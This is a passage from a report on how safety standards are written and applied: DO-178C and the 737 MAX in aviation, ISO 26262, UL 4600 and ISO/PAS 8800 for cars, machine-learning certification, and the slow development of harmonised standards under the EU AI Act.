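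They also permit competing Publicly Available Specifications, so if two groups of companies can't agree on a safety test, each might publish its own. This ends the deadlock but leaves buyers and regulators to choose between the tests, much as UL's and PGMA's rival standards did for generators.

A Publicly Available Specification can also be a document that an outside organisation has already published. The committee's chair can start the eight-week vote without a separate committee decision. An outside document can also become a full international standard after a four-week vote to begin the process and the usual 12-week enquiry. But if members' comments show that the text needs immediate changes, the committee has to end the adoption or, if the original organisation has agreed to this, send the document through the normal process. This route therefore saves time only if members accept the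 text largely as written. Europe's standards bodies have taken a different shortcut by allowing some of their AI standards to skip the final vote.

A workshop agreement departs furthest from the normal process. Any organisation can register, sometimes for a fee, though the organisers can limit numbers to keep interests balanced. The chair decides whether participants have reached consensus. ISO or IEC then publishes the text without a vote by national bodies, unless someone appeals within eight weeks of the workshop.

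Europe has a similar document, called a workshop agreement. *Opplæringstrinn II* (2020), training material from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge, lists agreement among the participants as the only approval a workshop agreement needs, whereas a European standard must pass a weighted vote of national members. Countries also have to withdraw national standards that conflict with a European standard, but not those that conflict with a workshop agreement. A regulator that relied on a workshop agreement would be relying on the judgement of whoever took part.

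## Standards for software and machine learning in aircraft and cars

Faster procedures don't help a committee that has no number to put in its standard. ASME can specify how thick a boiler's steel wall must be for a given pressure, and an engineer who is unsure of the steel can make the wall thicker. Software has no equivalent safety margin. It doesn't wear out, so it fails only when its instructions are wrong for the situation, and a backup computer running the same program will fail in the same way.

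Aviation regulators do have a target. A failure that would normally cause a crash should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. But nobody can show by testing alone that a program is this reliable. If a program fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, testers must run the program without a failure for long enough that a program failing at exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of surviving the test:

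T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3 billion hours

That is about 340,000 years for one computer, or 340 years for a thousand running day and night, and a change to the program could mean starting again. Committees have therefore specified how developers must work and what evidence they must produce.

### How DO-178 works

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178, from the American standards body RTCA. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes an equivalent text as ED-12. The first edition appeared in 1982, and revisions followed in 1985, 1992 and 2011. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) describes the 1992 edition as a complete rewrite. The committee for the 2011 edition, DO-178C, met for more than six years but mostly corrected and clarified the older text, because it had instructions to stay compatible with it.

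No law requires a manufacturer to follow DO-178C. The FAA accepts it as one way to show that software meets the airworthiness rules, and a company may propose another. In *AC 20-115D* (2017), the FAA explains how a company can develop new software using its existing processes based on the standard's 1992 edition.

Safety engineers first use standards other than DO-178 to determine the worst that could happen to the aircraft if the software behaved wrongly. The severity of that outcome sets a level from A to E, which determines how many objectives the developers must meet. The counts below come from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools.

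| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

An independent check requires someone other than an item's developer to verify it. The level also depends on the type of aircraft. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a catastrophic failure that requires level A in a large airliner may require only level C in many small private aircraft.

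Developers first write high-level requirements for the software, based on what the aircraft system needs. At level C and above, they also check the more detailed requirements from which programmers write the code. They must keep records linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Reviewers can follow these links in both directions to find unmet requirements and code that no requirement calls for.

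Developers then measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Suppose a program should sound a warning if the landing gear is up and either the aircraft is low or the flaps are set for landing.

| Test | Gear up | Aircraft low | Flaps set | Warning sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

At level C, the tests must run every statement in the code, which test 1 alone may do. At level B, the tests must also make the decision come out both true and false, so the developers add test 2. At level A, they must show that each condition can change the result on its own, which takes all four tests. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the gear, tests 1 and 3 only in the height, and tests 3 and 4 only in the flaps.

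None of these tests can show whether the warning should depend on the flaps. DO-178C leaves that to the engineers who set the system's requirements. But if developers add requirements of their own, they must report them to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, so that they can check for new hazards.

Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the argument that software meeting DO-178C's objectives is safe enough. They found that it depends heavily on a separate safety process and on correct system requirements, and that there was often no stated reason why a group of objectives should be sufficient. For example, developers of level D software must check that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and have the necessary links. Neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains why those checks are enough, so the choice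 seems to rest on the committee's experience.

### What the accident record can show

*Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B*, an article from about 2011 in the trade magazine New Electronics, credited the standard with remarkable success because no accident had been attributed solely to software. That measure leaves out accidents in which software was one of several causes, and most air accidents have several causes. In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 touched down too fast on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its software followed requirements that did not suit that landing, and held back the main braking aids for about nine seconds because the sensors did not yet show that the aircraft was firmly on the ground. The aircraft overran the runway and two people died.

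In October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight control software filtered out most such errors but could not handle two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The aircraft pitched down twice, injuring at least 110 passengers and nine crew. Australian investigators attributed the pitch-downs to a limitation in the design of the software's algorithm.

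Fatal accidents of this kind have still been very rare for the number of hours airliners fly. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, accept that aviation software has an excellent record but doubt that this proves the standard works, since careful developers might produce safe software without it. Nobody has properly measured the correlation between compliance and safety, which would be hard because failures are rare, editions change and some assessors are more lenient than others. A standard that worked for older aircraft might also work less well for more complex or autonomous ones.

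Their paper, which grew out of a 2014 workshop, describes several ways a standard might help. It could catch particular mistakes, teach developers good practice, or keep incompetent firms out of the market. It could also give certifiers leverage, because a company that needs their approval may agree to a safer design even when the standard doesn't strictly require one. Several participants thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards. If so, DO-178 matters most for weaker teams, and a competent regulator may account for part of its success.

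### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. On each flight, a false reading from a single sensor activated MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not keep control.

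Indonesia's final report, published in October 2019, found that MCAS relied on one sensor and that the Indonesian aircraft's sensor was misreading by 21 degrees. MCAS acted on the false reading as Boeing had designed it to. Boeing originally intended MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the tail by about 0.6 degrees. It later extended MCAS to low speeds and allowed up to 2.5 degrees.

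Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without reproducing the sensor failure. The test pilots therefore did not face the other alarms the failure would set off, such as a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude.

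A higher software level would not have corrected the assumption. Meeting all 71 objectives would have given stronger evidence that the program moved the tail exactly as specified, but the specification was dangerous.

The aircraft also had a software error that DO-178 is supposed to catch. Boeing's requirements called for an alert on every MAX when its two sensors disagreed, but the delivered software showed the alert only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and postponed fixing it. Indonesia's investigators listed the missing alert as a contributing factor because it could have helped pilots and mechanics identify the faulty sensor.

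The standards and guidance for assessing the safety of a whole aircraft were partly to blame. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would react quickly, but didn't clearly explain how to account for several alarms at once, and the Board asked the FAA to correct this. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, also recommended assessing changes to an aircraft as a whole rather than piece by piece.

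The FAA's certification of the aircraft was also at fault. The agency had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, which is different from letting a standards body write the rules. The panel found that the documents Boeing submitted did not present MCAS as a complete function, and that the FAA knew too little about it to judge it independently. It also saw signs of undue pressure on the employees doing the checking. A US House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and had called the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the test but did not tell the agency.

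Either fault alone could have let the design through. A fully independent inspector might still have approved MCAS by accepting the usual assumption about pilots, and better guidance could not have helped the FAA when it did not receive the test results. In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules on delegated certification and required the FAA to review the assumptions about human behaviour behind critical design features before delegating approval of those features.

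### Four standards for cars

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for hazards that arise when electrical or electronic equipment malfunctions. It appeared in November 2011 and at first covered only passenger cars. A second edition in 2018 added lorries, buses and motorcycles.

DO-178 levels depend on how bad a failure would be, but ISO 26262 levels also depend on how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could avoid harm. Engineers rate severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and difficulty of control from 1 to 3. Adding the ratings gives the same result as the standard's table. Totals of seven, eight, nine and ten correspond to levels A, B, C and D, with D the strictest. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

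A fault that could turn the steering wheel suddenly at motorway speed might be rated 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, a total of 10, which requires level D. A fault equally severe and hard to control, but possible only in a very rare situation, would total 7 and require level A. For level D, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. For software errors, it requires particular development and testing methods instead of setting such a target.

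Graydon and Holloway point out that ISO 26262 covers how to build an electronic stability control system safely, but not whether a car should have one, although that decision might matter more. The standard also barely covers equipment that works as designed and still behaves dangerously. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was not watching the road.

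ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise when nothing in the system is broken. ISO published it as a preliminary specification in January 2019, mainly for driver assistance, and as a full standard covering higher levels of automation in June 2022. Developers have to identify situations that their system handles badly, improve it, and search for dangerous situations they haven't yet thought of. Nobody can count the situations a developer has missed, so each company sets its own criterion for when the remaining risk is acceptable and has to justify it.

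ISO 26262's ratings give credit for a human driver who can take over, which is a problem for cars without one. Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600 for autonomous vehicles in April 2020. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. A company might claim that its car stops for pedestrians at night and offer the results of 10,000 tests. It would then have to argue that the people in those tests dressed and moved like the people the car will encounter on real roads. UL 4600 lists many hazards and common mistakes that the argument must cover, but sets no pass mark for driving. ISO 26262 had already required a safety case, but UL 4600 makes it the centre of the assessment.

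ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds detailed guidance for machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. It covers choosing training data, testing the trained model and monitoring it after release, and it adapts the two earlier ISO documents to these tasks. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which is a temporary document.

| Standard | First published | Main addition |
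|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2011 | Malfunctions of electronic equipment |
| ISO 21448 | 2019, full standard 2022 | Unsafe behaviour without a malfunction |
| UL 4600 | 2020 | A safety argument for vehicles without a driver |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Training data and trained models |

US federal vehicle safety standards require none of the four standards, and manufacturers certify their own cars. Carmakers' contracts commonly require suppliers to follow ISO 26262. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 but lets manufacturers show in other ways that their systems are safe.

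### Machine learning in aircraft

In aviation, machine learning undermines the evidence that DO-178 depends on. A neural network turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output using millions of numerical weights set during training. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that an engineer can't link a particular weight to a particular requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise is also of little use, because every input exercises the whole network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

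EUROCAE set up its committee WG-114 in June 2019 to write a standard for machine learning jointly with SAE International's committee G-34. The two committees published a statement of the problems in 2021. Their standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, applies to aircraft and air traffic control equipment. Under the standard, developers define what the model must do and the conditions in which it will operate. They then check the quality of the data, train the model, test it on separate data, and confirm that it performs as well on the aircraft's computer.

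According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only models that developers train on examples with known answers (supervised learning) and that stop learning before they enter service. It covers nothing above level C and leaves out information security and human factors, including how pilots respond to the system. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, could not agree on initial guidance for levels A and B.

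These exclusions are sensibly cautious, because the failure of a level C model in a large airliner should have an effect no worse than "major", and engineers can study a model more easily if it doesn't change in flight. But the severity rating can be wrong. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as no worse than major in normal flight, and a standard that excludes human factors provides no way to check the assumption about pilots that led to that mistake.

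Even this limited standard is late. In June 2024, *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date for a first public version. SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee moved its target to June 2026. EUROCAE's annual report then gave the third quarter of 2026 as the target. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. If the committee meets that date, the standard will have taken seven and a half years. A report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, should follow in June 2027.

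Regulators have not waited for a consensus standard on machine learning. The FAA worked with Collins Aerospace on a small neural network that suggests the best cruising altitude, and approved a method for certifying it. The pilot can ignore the suggestion, and the function is rated level D, a low-criticality level. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) had already argued that developers could certify such systems under existing rules, and warned that a consensus standard might take many years.

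The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) cited the unfinished standard in the AI rules it proposed in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet responded to the public comments. But in June, EASA extended its own guidance to reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, which the committee has left for later. A regulator can move faster partly because it doesn't need a committee's consent, but companies may then have to meet different demands in Europe and the United States.

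### From numbers to arguments

Two boiler inspectors who measure the same steel wall should agree on whether it is thick enough. Two assessors using DO-178C can agree that a requirement has a test, but may disagree about whether the test is good. Assessors using UL 4600 also have to decide whether the company's whole argument is convincing. Committees set numerical limits when they know how to measure safety. When they know less, they require processes, and when they know less still, they have each company construct its own argument. Europe has chosen a process standard for AI quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the standard has been formally recognized under the AI Act.

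A safety argument can cover a new design that no committee anticipated, but the result depends more on who assesses it. The thickness of a steel wall can be measured, whereas an assessor has to judge whether test data resemble real roads, and a lenient one can accept a weak explanation. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, though the assessor may work for the company being assessed. The pressure on Boeing's employees shows why that kind of independence may not be enough when a delay would be expensive.

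Process standards are also hard for newcomers to apply. EUROCAE reports that startups and drone companies often find DO-178C abstract and struggle to turn its objectives into engineering tasks. EUROCAE is writing a simpler standard for lower-risk software.

The FAA wants to restore some numerical requirements. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it worries that the draft aviation standard focuses too much on how developers train a model and too little on the resulting model. It expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and how completely the data cover the conditions of use, and then to show that the finished system meets them.

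Statistics can support modest targets of this kind. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one image in 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 independent test images without a failure. But consecutive frames from one flight are nearly identical, so 300,000 frames from ten flights amount to far fewer independent tests. They may also include no snow, smoke or unfamiliar airports. Even if the company calculates the error rate exactly, somebody has to judge whether the images represent the flights the aircraft will make.

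## Europe's attempt to specify AI safety through harmonised standards

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the data used to train a high-risk AI system to be "sufficiently representative" and leaves standards bodies to work out what that means. The Act is the largest attempt so far to delegate AI safety rules to consensus committees. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or supports the police and courts, as well as AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

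The Act is just as general about most of the other duties of providers, the companies that develop these systems. A system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and its provider must judge any remaining risk to be acceptable. The detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, and a provider that follows one listed in the EU's Official Journal gets a presumption of conformity. Makers of biometric systems have a further incentive, because they can assess their own systems only if they apply the standards in full, and otherwise need an outside body to do it. The standards do not cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, for which the Commission relies on a code of practice.

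*European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) lists ten subjects on which the Commission requested standards from CEN and CENELEC. The planned standards in the table come mainly from *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a set of slides by the secretariat of JTC 21, the joint committee that writes the standards.

| Requested subject | Planned standard | Latest reported stage |
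|---|---|---|
| Risk management | AI risk management | Draft (prEN 18228) |
| Data quality and governance | Datasets; bias | Bias standard in draft (prEN 18283) |
| Record-keeping | Trustworthiness framework; logging | Logging standard close to a ballot, autumn 2025 |
| Transparency | Trustworthiness framework | In development, September 2025 |
| Human oversight | Trustworthiness framework | In development, September 2025 |
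| Accuracy | Trustworthiness framework; computer vision | In development, September 2025 |
| Robustness | Trustworthiness framework | In development, September 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | In development, September 2025 |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published July 2026, listed October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Conformity assessment framework | In development, September 2025 |

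The draft numbers come from a catalogue page, AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*, and the news about logging comes from Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. On 2 December 2026, Arthur Cox still described EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard supporting the Act, so providers appear to have no presumption of conformity on the other nine subjects.

### Three years for one standard

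The Commission made its first request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Act, which did not appear in the Official Journal until July 2024. The committee therefore had the final law for only about nine of the 23 months. ISO's ordinary limit is 36 months, so the deadline would have been tight even for a familiar subject.

In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one based on the final law and moved the deadline to August 2026. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start that month, so even standards delivered on time would have left companies no time to adopt them.

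| Date | Event | Months since the first request |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | First request | 0 |
| July 2024 | AI Act published | 14 |
| June 2025 | Second request | 25 |
| October 2025 | Shortened procedure agreed; enquiry on the quality management draft begins | 29 |
| June 2026 | Vote on EN 18286 closes | 37 |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt and publish EN 18286 | 38 |
| October 2026 | Commission lists EN 18286 in the Official Journal | 41 |

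iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18286* dates the start of the enquiry to 30 October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026. EN 18286 was therefore adopted about 15 months after the original deadline and a few weeks before the new one. Drafting took 29 of the 38 months.

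This is close to ISO's 36-month limit, so the committee was not unusually slow with EN 18286 for a standards body. But it had existed since June 2021, and after five years it had finished a standard for only one of the ten subjects.

EN 18286 remains voluntary, although Digital Policy Alert labels it "in force" from 14 October 2026. On that date, the Commission published its decision to list the standard, and the presumption of conformity began. The presumption covers the duty in Article 17 of the Act, which does not apply until December 2027, almost 14 months later.

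### Postponing the law

Parliament and the Council used *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, to postpone that duty and the other high-risk requirements. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), requirements for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

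The regulation's preamble says the compliance burden was heavier than lawmakers had expected because the standards were late and member states were slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act requires. Neither the preamble nor the dates show how much each reason counted. A government that had appointed no authority would have had trouble enforcing the Act even with all the standards in place.

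Late standards were an official and important cause of the postponement, but they did not make it unavoidable. Lawmakers could have let the duties start without the standards, though providers would have faced more work and uncertainty. Article 41 of the Act also allows the European Commission to write "common specifications" itself when standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It preferred to keep helping the committee.

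The delay will still have effects after the new deadline. A high-risk system already on sale when the duties begin will be subject to them only if its provider later makes a significant change to its design, although a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A company could start selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original timetable, it would have had to start selling the tool before August 2026 to be exempt.

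In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the duties only after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council made those the fixed start dates. If the duties had still depended on that confirmation, anyone able to slow the committee down could also have delayed the law.

### What EN 18286 asks of a provider

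EN 18286 is a process standard for providers in any sector, and BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) notes that its structure follows Article 17. That article requires written policies and procedures on 13 matters, including design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, reporting serious incidents, and the responsibilities of managers and staff. How elaborate the policies and procedures must be depends partly on the company's size.

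Suppose a company sells software that shortlists job applicants. Article 17 requires it to have procedures for testing the software before, during and after development, and to decide how often to test. In one test, the software shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 equally qualified women, so women are chosen at 75% of the men's rate. The company's procedures set a minimum of 80%, so it must correct the software. A competitor with the same software has set its minimum at 70% and can go on selling it.

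Both companies could have a written limit, a manager responsible for it and complete test records, and an auditor could confirm that each had followed its own procedures. These checks make it hard for a company to go without a limit or ignore the one it chose, but they don't establish which limit protects applicants well enough. The standards on bias, accuracy and risk management could narrow the choice, but none has a reference published in the Official Journal yet. Until those references are published, the main outside constraint on the 70% limit is discrimination law, which applied before the AI Act.

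CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says the standard will give consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. The European consumer organisation ANEC worked on the standard from the beginning and argued for clear requirements. Whether consumers get those safeguards will depend a good deal on the limits providers set for themselves.

The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI, unsuitable, although adopting it could have saved the committee time. Hennessy and Mügge explain that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to an organisation's operations, while the Act is concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights. If recruitment software rejects qualified women, for example, the employer risks a lawsuit and the women lose the chance of a job. The employer could reduce its legal risk by hiring good lawyers while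 doing little for the women. Members of JTC 21 also objected that ISO/IEC 42001 is about organisations, whereas the Act regulates products.

The Commission will assess the remaining standards against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Requirements must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible. Requirements should also concern the product itself rather than the company's competence or resources, a criterion that a quality management standard can hardly meet. In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the drafts. They found problems with the drafts' structure and scope, how detailed the technical requirements were, and how the standards fitted together.

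### Why the work took so long

The JTC 21 secretariat told member states that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind. JTC 21 had few earlier texts to borrow from, whereas a committee writing a boiler code could start from rules that insurers and states had already tried. The Commission had also ruled out the most obvious existing text for quality management.

Fundamental rights raised a different difficulty. Hennessy and Mügge argue that how much bias a standard should accept in an AI system is an ethical question beyond the technical expertise of standards bodies. Engineers can measure the gap between men and women in the shortlisting example, but measurement won't tell them whether 70% or 80% is the right limit. Committees have made such judgements before, including for the cylinder that tests small parts of toys, but in that case nobody disputed that the hazard,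 choking, was bad. People disagree about what fairness requires, and two reasonable definitions can conflict when groups of applicants differ.

JTC 21's size also slowed its work. More than 1,000 experts take part in the committee, which Hennessy and Mügge describe as the largest technical committee at CEN and CENELEC. Around 200 people registered for its November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The secretariat noted that consensus among so many interests takes time.

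Even so, many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. Someone who knows machine learning may not know how to write a requirement that an auditor can check, and people who can do both are scarce and have plenty of other work. The secretariat asked national standards bodies to support the new experts and to make sure that the comments they sent in were of high quality and reflected a national consensus.

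The people who offer these explanations all have a reason not to blame deliberate obstruction. Companies that expected the standards to cost them money had a motive to prolong the argument, as Simcoe found with Internet protocols, but no comparable study of JTC 21 exists. In principle, a researcher could repeat Simcoe's comparison. By Hennessy and Mügge's count, 31 of the committee's 40 projects in November 2025 were meant to become harmonised standards, and the other nine would have less legal effect. If companies were stalling, the 31 should have moved more slowly than the nine, though so few projects would support only a tentative answer.

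### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards and that the Commission was failing to ensure openness and accountability. Because harmonised standards form part of EU law, the group wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, and to require a better balance of interests.

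Outsiders can't easily check who is right about the balance. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct discourages participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics.

The best evidence of the committee's makeup is a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent out in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee. The results are on a platform that requires a login. The total is hard to interpret without the response rate and separate figures for each group. An "independent" expert, for example, might be a consultant with industry clients.

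The total is also compatible with industry holding almost half the places. That is more than the one-third that ANSI's criterion allows a single interest on a safety committee, although ANSI would count AI developers and the businesses that use AI separately. A headcount also doesn't measure influence, because large companies can afford to attend more meetings. However, national standards bodies make the final decisions, so experts who dominate a working group still have to persuade people outside it.

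The Commission defended a central role for industry in writing the standards, arguing that the work takes technical knowledge and that companies are the standards' main users. It also rejected using its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules for standards-writing, because they would exclude companies that provide AI systems.

Other interests have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives these three organisations and an environmental coalition a combined average of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. The Commission accepts that they still struggle with the length and cost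 of the process.

They have less access at the international level, where some of the European texts originate. Hennessy and Mügge estimate that about 20 projects of the ISO and IEC committee on AI overlap with JTC 21's programme. Some ISO and IEC committees have refused liaison status to the trade unions, the small firms' organisation and the environmental coalition, so a group that takes part in European standardisation may have no say in the first version of a text.

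In their reply, CEN and CENELEC pointed to the public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. Their rules restrict working documents to the participating bodies. They said they had still done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. These help people follow the work, but people can't learn from them who proposed a particular clause or who employs that person.

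The Commission also argued that the Court of Justice's ruling in *Public.Resource.Org* does not cover drafts and minutes, because they have no legal effects, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to documents from the drafting process.

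Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records no maladministration. Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society. She also made suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The Ombudsman has no authority over private organisations, so her decision clears the Commission's supervision but does not settle whether large companies dominate JTC 21.

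### The Commission's part in the work

Hennessy and Mügge argue that the Commission has been much more closely involved in drafting the AI standards than the New Approach's usual division of labour implies.

The Commission has said that it is involved "much more than usual". Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises how the Act is applied. They attend plenary and working group meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but have no vote. The Commission also decided that its own staff would assess the finished standards, a task it usually leaves to outside consultants.

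If officials point out early that a draft misreads the Act, the committee can correct it before the Commission has to reject a finished standard. The Commission says such rejections were common when it relied on consultants. It maintains that its officials do not take part in the drafting.

Hennessy and Mügge heard from two JTC 21 members that officials had commented on the content of drafts that conflicted with the Act. They treat this evidence cautiously because it comes from a few confidential interviews, and their summary does not list it as an observed form of control. It is also unclear where advice on the law ends and drafting begins, since an official who tells a working group that its definition of risk won't satisfy the Act has effectively vetoed that definition.

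Hennessy and Mügge's strongest claim concerns the October 2025 decision to shorten the procedure. They write that if the standards bodies acted under pressure from the Commission, the decision went well beyond the Commission's remit and came close to a public takeover of private standard-setting. The Commission did apply some pressure, as it has acknowledged urging CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delays, but nothing public shows that it dictated the remedy. Hennessy and Mügge finished their interviews in March 2025, seven months before the decision, so on this point they rely on announcements and press reports.

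Governments often delegate technical rules because they lack the expertise to write them, but the Commission has had to build up much of that expertise to supervise JTC 21. Reviewing a draft still takes fewer people than writing one, and companies contribute knowledge that officials don't have. But a government could not supervise a committee this closely without hiring AI specialists.

### Publishing without a final vote

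CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the October 2025 measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. Each draft would still go to a public enquiry. If the result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without the usual formal vote, and the committee would address the enquiry comments in the next version. The two bodies aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

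The standards bodies called the measures exceptional and temporary. At the time, the heavy duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in ten months, and companies had no agreed way to show that they had met them. A small group can also settle the wording of a draft much faster than hundreds of people. Every national body could still vote at the enquiry stage, and anyone could object.

The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned of serious unintended consequences and a loss of consensus. According to Hennessy and Mügge, national bodies in Europe and the United States also raised concerns. After working group members had argued over a draft for years, a few of their colleagues would now finish it, and the choice of those colleagues could affect the outcome.

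Postponing the comments may matter more than skipping the final vote. ISO and IEC also skip that vote when a draft needs no technical changes. Suppose a national body supports a European draft on accuracy but points out that a test gives misleading results for rare cases. The committee could normally correct the test before the final vote, but under the shortened procedure it would publish the faulty test and begin work on a new version of the standard. The Commission could refuse to list the standard or exclude the clause containing the test, but then the committee would have saved little time. If the Commission missed the problem, providers could use the faulty test to claim conformity until the new version was ready.

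The quality management standard seems to have taken the longer route. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026. If the enquiry lasted the usual 12 weeks, it ended around 22 January, and handling the comments and holding the vote took another 20 weeks. The shortcut could save roughly that much time on each standard, which is modest compared with the 29 months the committee spent on the draft. This suggests that the small drafting group could save more time than dropping the vote.

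Postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 has weakened but not removed the case for haste. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its listing in the Official Journal. At that pace, another draft would have to enter its enquiry by about 18 December 2026 to be listed before the duties begin. Cutting 20 weeks from the process would move that deadline to early May 2027. A draft that entered its enquiry on either date would be listed just as companies had to comply, leaving them no time to redesign or retest their systems.

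## How safety rules for the most capable AI models are being set

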